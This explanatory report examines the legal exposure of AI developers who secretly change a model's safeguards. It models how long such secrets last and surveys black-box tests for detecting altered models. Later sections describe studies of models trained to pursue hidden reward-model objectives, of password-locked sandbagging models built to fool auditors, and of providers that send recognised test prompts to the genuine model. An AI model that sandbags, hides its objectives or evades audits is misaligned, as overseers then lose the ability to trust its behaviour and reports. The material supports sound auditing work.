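A customer suing for breach of contract must show that a valid contract existed, that the customer kept to it, that the developer broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. A system card is usually not part of the contract, and standard terms often cap the developer's liability and let it change the service. A business that negotiated a written description of the service has a better claim. It could recover roughly the difference in value between the model it paid for and the one it got.

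Consumers can also sue under state false advertising laws, some of which apply even when the product works properly. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), California's Supreme Court let a man sue over locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts, because he said he would not have bought them without the label. By the same reasoning, someone who subscribed to a chatbot because its developer promised never to loosen safeguards for the military might have a claim if the promise was false, even if their own chatbot worked as advertised.

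Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a misled customer can get money back and a court order to stop the practice, but not ordinary damages. Many consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. State attorneys general do not have to go to arbitration, and in California they can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The total can be large if a court counts each misled subscriber as a separate violation.

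### When the government is the misled customer

The False Claims Act applies when a company knowingly makes a false claim for payment from the US government, or a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a bill can be false if it describes what the company supplied but leaves out a breach of a material requirement. The Court added that if the government pays despite knowing about the breach, that is strong evidence the requirement was not material.

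The agency in the example asked for fewer refusals, so the developer did not deceive it. The Act would matter if the developer had hidden something from the agency, for example by promising a model with no undisclosed restrictions but leaving in a classifier that silently sends some requests to a weaker model. If this reduced the value of the service by $2 million, the government could recover three times that amount, plus a penalty of between $14,308 and $28,619 (2025 rates) for each false claim. If each of 12 monthly invoices counted as a false claim, the total would be about $6.2 million to $6.3 million.

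An employee can bring a False Claims Act case on the government's behalf and normally keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, which gives insiders a financial reason to reveal a hidden change. The government has already used the Act against technology suppliers. In 2019 Cisco agreed to pay $8.6 million to settle claims that it had sold federal and state agencies video-surveillance software with a security flaw it knew about.

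### Fines in the EU and California

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the provider, intentionally or negligently, broke its duties under the Act, gave false or incomplete information, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out measures the Commission requested. It does not have to show that the hidden change harmed anyone. A company that builds on the model can file a complaint but receives none of the fine.

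California's SB 53 sets a much lower maximum. A large frontier developer can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for making a banned false statement, failing to provide a required document or incident report, or failing to follow its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company with billions in revenue, $1 million is a small cost unless the state can count many violations, and it is far less than Volkswagen paid over its emissions software.

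In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. SB 53 covers only some of the incidents that have worried the public. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the hack by OpenAI's systems that summer, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called a mistake.

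### When state secrets keep a case out of court

If the hidden change was made for a military or intelligence agency, a claimant with a good case may still be unable to prove it. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The dead included three civilian engineers, whose widows sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal and set out the rules of the state-secrets privilege. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge must then decide, if possible without reading the document, whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. Once the privilege applies, the claimant cannot overcome it, however much they need the evidence. The accident report, which became public decades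 later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment.

The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, so a developer cannot use it to protect itself. But if the government claims it, the judge excludes the secret evidence and may dismiss the case if neither side can argue it fairly without that evidence. For example, the engineer Nira Schwartz sued the defence contractor TRW under the False Claims Act, alleging that it had misrepresented how well its software could tell enemy warheads from decoys. The court dismissed her suit after the government claimed the privilege.

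The state secrets privilege can still protect information after it leaks. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government stop former CIA contractors from confirming that the agency had run a detention site in Poland, although journalists and a European court had already said so. A court could therefore bar a developer's engineers from testifying about an agency's altered model even after a newspaper had revealed it.

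The Totten bar can stop a case even earlier. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a man who said President Lincoln had hired him to spy on the Confederacy sued for his unpaid wages. The Supreme Court refused to hear the claim because the lawsuit itself would reveal a secret contract. The bar could prevent a developer from suing an intelligence agency over a contract whose existence is secret. It would be a poor fit for a contract that the government has announced, even if the terms are classified, so most disputes over such contracts would depend on *Reynolds*.

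These doctrines apply in American courts and would not stop the European Commission from fining a developer that refused to answer its questions. The developer could still argue that the AI Act did not cover the agency's version.

### Would the government-contractor defence cover a removed safeguard?

A developer might instead argue that it only built what the government ordered. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, since it opened outward and water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

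1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the government must be able to choose between safety and military effectiveness, and that contractors would refuse military work or charge more for it if juries could hold them liable for the government's choices.

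Suppose a soldier is injured after following the agency model's instructions for handling explosives, which the public model would have refused to give. The soldier generally cannot sue the government for an injury suffered in service, so he sues the developer. Whether the developer meets the first condition depends heavily on what the agency put in writing. A request to "make it refuse less" leaves nearly every design decision to the developer. The Court gave a similar example, in which an official orders standard helicopters by model number and so makes no real choice about how the hatch opens. The developer would have a much stronger defense if the agency had approved a document listing the topics on which the model should stop refusing, the filters to remove and the tests it had to pass.

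The second condition is hard to meet because training can have side effects. Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that further training, even on harmless examples, could make models more willing to answer dangerous requests. If the agency approved fewer refusals about explosives and the model also began giving reckless medical advice, the developer would struggle to argue that the advice conformed to the specification.

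The third condition requires the developer to have told the agency what it found in its own tests. The defence would fail if the developer knew that the altered model often gave wrong instructions about explosives and did not report this.

*Boyle* could therefore cover the removal of a safeguard if the government had specifically agreed to it with full knowledge of the risks. It would not cover false statements to the public about that safeguard, because the developer could supply the different model the agency wanted without claiming that every deployment had the classifier. The defence also displaces only state law, so it gives no protection against the FTC, the SEC or the False Claims Act.

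### Enforcement against AI developers so far

The FTC has brought several cases over false statements about AI. In 2021 it alleged that the photo app Everalbum had misled users about its facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required the company to delete the models it had built with those photos, which could hurt an AI developer far more than a fine. In 2024 the agency accused Evolv, which makes AI-based weapons scanners, of exaggerating what its product could detect. That year Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over claims about how rarely its medical AI made things up. None of these cases involved a secret second configuration.

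The FTC opened a much larger inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry covers possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it also includes METR, an independent group that tests AI models. On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the demands covered marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The FTC could use them to compare what the companies did with what they told customers.

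The inquiry arose from incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and there is no public report that the FTC is looking for hidden configurations. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By November 4 it had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The article also reported that Anthropic had warned investors that the inquiry could force changes to its models' design.

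Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* describes their claim that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. The states seek civil penalties, an order against misleading safety claims, damages, and profits made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI says it has introduced protections for different age groups and will keep improving them. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations. If they do, they may have to decide whether broad assurances of safety are specific enough to be false.

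No court is publicly known to have decided whether a developer is liable under Section 5, Rule 10b-5, contract law, state consumer law or the False Claims Act because an AI model's safeguards secretly differed from their public description. Nor has a court applied *Reynolds*, *Totten* or *Boyle* to a safeguard removed from an AI model. No fine under Article 101 or penalty under SB 53 is publicly known for a secret change to safeguards, though both powers took effect only in 2026.

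## Models of how long a secret lasts

The penalties for secretly changing an AI system's safeguards apply only if somebody finds out. Two academics have modelled how secrets come out, though neither was writing about AI. The physicist David Robert Grimes wrote a formula for the chance that an insider exposes a secret, and the legal scholar David Pozen described what makes some secrets harder for outsiders to notice.

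### Grimes's formula

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked whether large alleged conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. He assumed that people who know a secret generally try to keep it, that each has a small chance p every year of exposing it, deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak ends the secret.

One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p. If N people know and each acts independently, they all keep it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the yearly chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant rate, which makes the chance of exposure within t years:

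L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Nobody can observe p directly, so Grimes worked backwards from three US government programmes that had already come out. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it became public, and solved for p:

- PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, lasted about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gives a p of about 4.09 in a million.
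- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. With 6,700 people and 25 years, p is about 4.20 in a million.
- The FBI's forensic laboratory used unsound methods that helped convict innocent people. With 500 people and six years, p is about 245 in a million.

Grimes used the lowest value for his main results. If 1,000 people know a secret, that value gives about a 0.4% chance of exposure each year, or 4% over ten years. The highest value gives a much greater chance.

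| People who know | Exposed within ten years, p = 4.09 in a million | Exposed within ten years, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 33% | over 99.9% |

To keep the risk below 5% over ten years, an organisation could tell about 1,250 people at the lowest value of p, but only about 20 at the highest.

### Errors in the model and its data

Three days after the paper came out, a reader pointed out a mistake in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016). For secrets whose keepers gradually die, Grimes had put a changing rate into a formula that works only for a constant one. His graphs therefore showed that the chance of a secret having already come out fell over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk as the number of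 keepers changes. The results for a constant number of keepers, including those in the table, stayed the same.

Another commenter in the same thread objected that three cases were far too few to estimate p, especially when one value was more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest. That is a reasonable defence of Grimes's argument, since he wanted to show that large conspiracies would fail even on assumptions that favoured them. But a developer who uses the lowest value to decide whether to hide something is choosing the most optimistic of the three estimates of how long the secret will last.

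The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises a deeper problem, that the sample contains only secrets that came out. Secrets still hidden would lower the estimate of p, but nobody can count them. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias. Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines that intelligence agencies had secretly weakened, kept its secret for decades. Studies of corporate fraud have tried to estimate how much goes undetected.

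Hagen's criticism of the headcounts, by contrast, implies that Grimes's p is too low. Grimes counted whole institutions, although most NSA employees probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 of them did, the same calculation gives a p of about 409 in a million, a hundred times higher. A developer that counts only the 50 employees who know about a change, but uses Grimes's lowest p, gets a 0.2% risk of exposure over ten years. With the p based on 300 people, the risk is 18%.

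Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee study was unethical from its start in 1932, so Grimes should have counted 40 years of secrecy, not 25. That would lower the p estimated from Tuskegee to about 2.6 in a million. But Hagen goes too far in treating the 40 years as a simple proof that the analysis is invalid, because even with Grimes's lowest p, a secret known to 6,700 people has about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long.

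A leak does not always end a secret either. As Hagen points out, Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees also came forward before Snowden. Their reports had little effect, unlike Snowden's, which came with documents. How quickly a disclosed fact becomes widely known depends on who reads it. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals while the study was still running, but a blogger drew attention to Fable 5's hidden safeguard a day after the system card came out.

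### Are insiders independent and alike?

The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to leak. Suppose 100 people each have a 1% chance of leaking this year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. If they would all leak in response to the same event, such as a scandal at the company, and otherwise all stay silent, the chance is 1%. Real organisations fall between these extremes, so assuming independence can overstate the risk even when the average p is right.

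Grimes restates the corrected model in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, and describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept quiet for nine years is as likely to leak in the tenth year as in the first. An article in the magazine Little Atoms questions this because some secrets matter less over time, and people may then guard them less carefully. It also notes that a dead person's papers can turn up in an attic.

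People also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people who know a secret strongly object to it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it every year, while the other 990 have Grimes's lowest p. The risk of a leak over ten years rises from 4% to about 63%. The 1% is invented for illustration, but the calculation shows that a few people who object to a secret can add more risk than hundreds of loyal people.

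### Deep and shallow secrets

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) classifies government secrets by who knows about them and what they know. Pozen took the terms "deep" and "shallow" from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied them to secrets between private parties, such as the two sides of a contract. He calls a government secret deep if a small group of similar officials hides the fact that it exists, so that outsiders cannot learn about, check or influence what the group does. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding something and can roughly estimate what it is. Many secrets fall between the two.

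Pozen places a secret on this scale by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. He gives the example of a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, nearly all of them have similar training and are used to keeping secrets. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome, because their job is to enforce the law and the plot would be illegal. Safety evaluators at an AI developer might play a similar role. Their job is to judge whether a model is dangerous, so they have a professional reason to object if the company secretly removes a safeguard.

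The US government publishes its rules for classifying documents, so citizens know that it keeps certain kinds of secrets. Pozen argues that these rules do little to warn citizens about a secret they could not have imagined, such as the government's radiation experiments on people during the Second World War. Similarly, if one agency had a Claude model without its biological-weapons classifier, few people would guess it from the government exceptions in Anthropic's usage policy. The missing classifier would be a deep secret, even though the existence of exceptions would be a shallow one.

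People can influence a plan only if they learn about it early enough. Pozen would still count the assassination plot as a deep secret even if the public found out immediately after the killing. A legislator who hears about an agency's altered model before it is used can ask for limits on it, but limits adopted later are of little help to anyone the model has already harmed.

Fewer people could leak a deep secret, but Pozen suggests, more tentatively, that very deep secrets may give insiders more reason to leak. Someone who objects to a shallow secret can argue with people in other offices and, to some extent, outside the government, while someone who objects to a deep secret may have nobody to turn to except the press. Pozen thinks this may explain why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's secret surveillance programme.

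Two of Grimes's cases fit this pattern. Peter Buxtun went to the press about the Tuskegee study after his managers dismissed his concerns, and Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before he exposed problems at the FBI laboratory. These few cases cannot show how often ignored employees go public, but they suggest that a developer should pay attention to how it handles internal objections as well as to how many people it tells about a secret change.

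Depth also affects what outsiders can do. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy?* (2010) notes that people find it hard to make a FOIA request for records they do not know exist. Pozen adds that people are more likely to feel deceived when a secret comes out without warning. But shallow secrets can also conceal illegal government conduct, writes Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University.

### Combining scattered facts

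Outsiders can sometimes work out a secret without a leak by combining pieces of information that seem insignificant alone. Lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers it uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but observes that people usually invoke it as an argument. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, the US government has increasingly used it to resist FOIA requests since the September 11, 2001 attacks.

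Journalists can use the same method. Suppose a defence agency announces a contract with an AI developer, and the developer advertises for engineers with security clearances to fine-tune models. The developer states in its system card that its refusal tests cover only general-access models. An analyst then says at a conference that the agency's model summarised a violent message that the public model refuses to read. Together, these facts suggest that the agency has a version with looser safeguards.

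The evidence would still not be proof, because the agency might be using the ordinary model with a different system prompt, or the public model might refuse the message only sometimes. But the journalist would now know what to ask for in a records request. Pozen points out that keeping even the outline of a policy secret deprives outsiders of material for such a mosaic, and that these outsiders include citizens and allies who could have helped improve the policy. A larger circle of insiders also communicates more, which gives outsiders more to piece together. Grimes's formula doesn't account for outsiders discovering a secret in this way.

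### Applying the models to an AI configuration

Suppose 50 people at the developer know about the agency's altered model: training staff, safety staff, cleared engineers, and the lawyers and executives who approved the contract. Another 950 people at the agency and the cloud company that hosts the model also know. With Grimes's lowest p, the chance that one of these 1,000 people exposes the change within ten years is 4%.

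The number of people who know the secret is uncertain, because some may know only part of it. An employee of the cloud company may know that the agency runs a special model without knowing that it refuses fewer requests. An analyst who uses the model every day may notice how willing it is to help, but not know that the developer promised the public something else. Neither could expose the whole secret alone, though a journalist who spoke to both might be able to.

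The number of people who know is also likely to grow. Ross argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that people's tendency to talk cannot rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. But a developer that replaces its models every few months has to alter and test each new version, often with new staff, while former employees still remember the old versions. If 100 more people learn the secret each year, Grimes's corrected formula gives a risk of about 6% over ten years instead of 4%.

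The largest difference from Grimes's cases is that an AI system answers questions. If a developer secretly changes a public model, millions of users can notice odd answers, and researchers can run statistical tests for a change. Suppose, purely for illustration, that outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the change each year. If only 50 insiders know and each has Grimes's lowest p, the total risk of exposure over ten years is about 40%, nearly all of it from outsiders, so limiting the number of insiders would do little to protect the secret.

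Leaks are also easier to confirm when a model is public, because an employee can tell a journalist which questions to try. Outsiders cannot send questions to a model on a classified network, and an insider may need to reveal classified documents to prove the claim. How long the secret lasts there depends much more on the number and attitudes of the people with access.

The formula is more useful for comparing plans than for predicting when a secret will come out. When the risk is small, it is roughly N × p × t, so doubling the number of people who know, or the time the secret must last, roughly doubles the risk. A secret may need to last only until it has served its purpose. If 1,000 people know, the risk over one year is about 0.4% at Grimes's lowest p and 20% at his highest.

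A developer can also use the range of p to test whether secrecy is worth the cost. If exposure would cost $500 million and 1,000 people would know about the change for ten years, the expected loss is about $20 million at the lowest p and $440 million at the highest. If secrecy would earn $100 million, the decision depends almost entirely on which value of p is right, and that cannot be determined from Grimes's three cases.

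Pozen's distinction suggests that the developer could instead announce that the agency has a version with different safeguards and keep the technical details confidential. Journalists would then know what to investigate, but employees could discuss their objections more openly, and the public would have less reason to feel deceived if the details came out.

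## Tests that detect a changed AI system

Outsiders can test a public AI system by sending it requests and comparing its answers with those of a system they trust. Testers with black-box access see only the answers, while those with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. Researchers designed most published black-box tests to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly run a cheaper one. The same tests can reveal some changes to safeguards, because retraining a model or rewriting its system prompt also changes its answers.

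### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it calculates. Two different answers are therefore not evidence of a change, and a tester has to compare many answers to see whether two systems differ by more than chance.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model, run from weights that the developer has published. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where both answers have the same token, and then calculates:

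D = (average matches among the reference answers) + (average matches among the service's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

If the systems are the same, D is close to zero. Suppose the reference answers share 12 tokens with each other on average, the service's answers share 14, and answers from different systems share 10. D is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester repeatedly mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates D. If random splits rarely produce a D as large as 6, the two systems probably differ.

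A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. The simulated changes included watermarking and quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on computer code and then tested how it continued Wikipedia articles. After one pass through the training data, the test detected the change more than half the time. A tester looking for changed safeguards may therefore not need to guess which topic the developer retrained the model on.

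In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves one model), run by nine companies and all offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the 31 answered differently from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that could affect answers. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed; the paper declares this interest.

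The result shows that undisclosed differences were common, but it does not show that anyone had changed a safeguard. A bug, a cheaper way of running the model or a badly implemented setting could each cause a failed test.

The test also needs a baseline. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so an outsider can only compare Claude with itself, either at an earlier date or through another account. A comparison over time misses any difference present from the start. A comparison between accounts could show that a developer gives suspected competitors a worse model, but only if the tester controls a suspected account.

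### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service only once, because repeating a question may attract attention. The tester then generates 100 answers to each prompt on their own reference copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them by how likely the reference model was to choose its words. If the service runs the same model, its answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so too many near one end means that something has changed.

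This test is good at detecting hidden instructions. Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly adds a system prompt telling the model to ignore its safeguards. They varied the share of requests that got this prompt from none to all, and on average across those shares the test detected the change in 86% to 90% of trials. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples, whether harmful or harmless. But it mostly missed 8-bit quantisation, a mild form of quantisation. For two of the three models, it flagged that change about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an unchanged model by accident.

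Some services return text along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model calculated before choosing a token. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities at two different times.

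A score called AUC measures a test's accuracy as the probability that it rates a randomly chosen changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On a set of small changes, the newer method scored 0.915, against 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the older test.

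Because the method is cheap, the researchers could watch 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, whose users might expect more stability. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Without the providers' confirmation, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 were false alarms. The method also does not work on most services, since only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities.

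The same research group then achieved similar sensitivity from text alone, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Testers can often set a model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At zero temperature, the model should always choose its most likely token. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the hardware make the model alternate between them. The group calls these prompts border inputs. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

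If a model picks each of two tied tokens half the time, three answers to the same prompt will match in a quarter of cases even if nothing has changed, so one prompt is weak evidence of a change. With five such prompts, the chance that an unchanged model gives three matching answers to every one is 0.25^5, or about one in 1,000. In tests on small models, five prompts with three answers each gave an AUC of 0.9, and running this test hourly costs about $2.20 a year.

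The group followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. This confirmed case at least shows that the method can find real substitutions in commercial services.

In fingerprinting, the tester sends a fixed list of questions and uses a program trained to recognise different models' answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this method to 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. Eleven failed the identity check. At two of these services, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 resembled Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3. Fingerprinting is useful for finding such crude swaps, but it is meant to recognise a model despite small modifications, so it is poorly suited to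 finding a modified safeguard.

### Honest differences and evasive providers

Two honest companies can serve the same model with different settings, such as a higher temperature or an added default system prompt. A test that treats every difference as suspicious will wrongly flag both. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem in the case of providers that secretly send only some requests to a cheaper model.

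The method scores each answer by how surprising it is under the claimed model, compared with how surprising that model's answers normally are:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest change of settings shifts the scores of all the answers together. The tester corrects for this by finding the temperature at which the scores average about zero. A substitute model produces some answers that stay surprising after this correction, so the tester counts those with a z above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the tester first runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 honest combinations of settings and sees how many such answers each produces.

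With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped the model in 10% of requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. It did much worse when the substitute was very similar to the real model. In one experiment, the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, answered 10% of requests, and the test never caught it.

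The company also adapted the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues to tolerate the same honest settings. In the main experiments with short answers, neither adapted test caught any 10% substitution. The comparison comes from the developer of the competing test, but it is fair to conclude that some of the sensitivity in the earlier results comes from treating harmless differences as violations.

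| Test | Answers per check | What the tester compares them with |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Answers from a reference copy or an earlier date |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Answers from a reference copy |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | 10 | Log probabilities from another date |
| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | 15 | Answers from an earlier date |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | The claimed model's own probabilities, under several honest settings |

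A provider can also try to cheat by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes. Volkswagen's cars similarly recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, which researchers exposed by measuring emissions on the road. Testers of AI systems can do the equivalent by using prompts that look like ordinary use. Asking the model what it is does not help much, because Cai and colleagues could often make other companies' models claim to be Llama just by adding a system prompt.

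Providers can also make testing harder without cheating. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which stopped researchers from buying one token at a time there, though they could still do so through OpenAI's own API. There is no evidence that OpenAI was trying to stop audits.

### How many requests a safeguard test needs

A tester who cares specifically about safeguards can measure refusals directly. The tester sends the same borderline requests to two systems, such as two accounts with one developer, and counts how many each declines. If the true refusal rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of requests needed for each system is roughly:

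n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the systems are the same. The 0.84 gives 80% power. For refusal rates of 10% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1096 / 0.0064, or about 134 requests per system. A slightly more cautious version gives about 140, which almost anyone with an account could send in an afternoon.

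Small differences are much harder to find. Telling 10% from 8% takes about 3,200 requests per system. The choice of requests also matters, because two systems with very different safeguards may both answer every question about cooking. A tester who repeats the check every day at a 5% significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a far stricter threshold when monitoring log probabilities, counting a change only if their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

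Suppose a hidden safeguard affects 0.05% of a service's traffic, or one request in 2,000. A tester who sends n random requests misses it with probability (1 − 0.0005)^n. To bring this down to 5%, the tester needs about 6,000 requests.

Even then, the tester has probably triggered the safeguard only a few times and may not notice. If the safeguard returns a slightly worse answer without an error message, it looks like an ordinary mistake. Suppose the model normally gives a poor answer to 1% of requests, and the safeguard raises this to 1.05%. Detecting the increase with 80% power would take more than 600,000 random requests to each system, and someone would have to grade all the answers.

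A vague tip about what the safeguard is for can save a tester thousands of requests. If the safeguard affects half of all requests on a particular subject, five requests on that subject have a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. A hundred would provide enough affected answers to compare with those from another account. Anthropic's system card provided such a tip about Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

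Users can miss changes that affect far more than 0.05% of requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite technical faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

### Searching for an unknown change

A model is harder to audit when auditors don't know what might be wrong with it. Researchers study this by training a model to behave in an unwanted way and then challenging auditors to identify the behavior.

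Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the system used to grade models in training, even where this made its answers worse for users. They then gave the model to four teams to audit. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests, and it failed. One team's failure is too little evidence to show that auditing through requests alone cannot work. The training data also contained direct clues that a regulator with only the weights would not have.

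The UK's AI Security Institute ran a more adversarial experiment with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. Sandbagging resembles what happens when a developer secretly gives some customers a weakened model.

A "red team" trained five models. Two were "sandbaggers", which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were normal but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A "blue team" of three or four auditors then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They could talk to the models and inspect their internal calculations, but not train them further. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging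 all three normal models.

The red team trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Black-box methods failed to detect them. Probes, which are simple programs that check a model's internal calculations for signs of deception, did better on one sandbagger, but odd habits in the normal models also triggered them.

In the next phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored a sandbagger's full ability on that test. But the same training sometimes improved normal models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. A regulator who suspects that a customer's model is secretly weakened may therefore find permission to train a copy more useful than permission to look inside it. The European Commission can now ask for a model's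 weights, which would allow it to train a copy.

Taylor and colleagues caution that the game had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed in general. The red team also trained the models specifically to fool auditors, so the results are quite a good guide to how auditors would do against a developer that wants to hide something, but a poor guide to how well they would find accidental faults.

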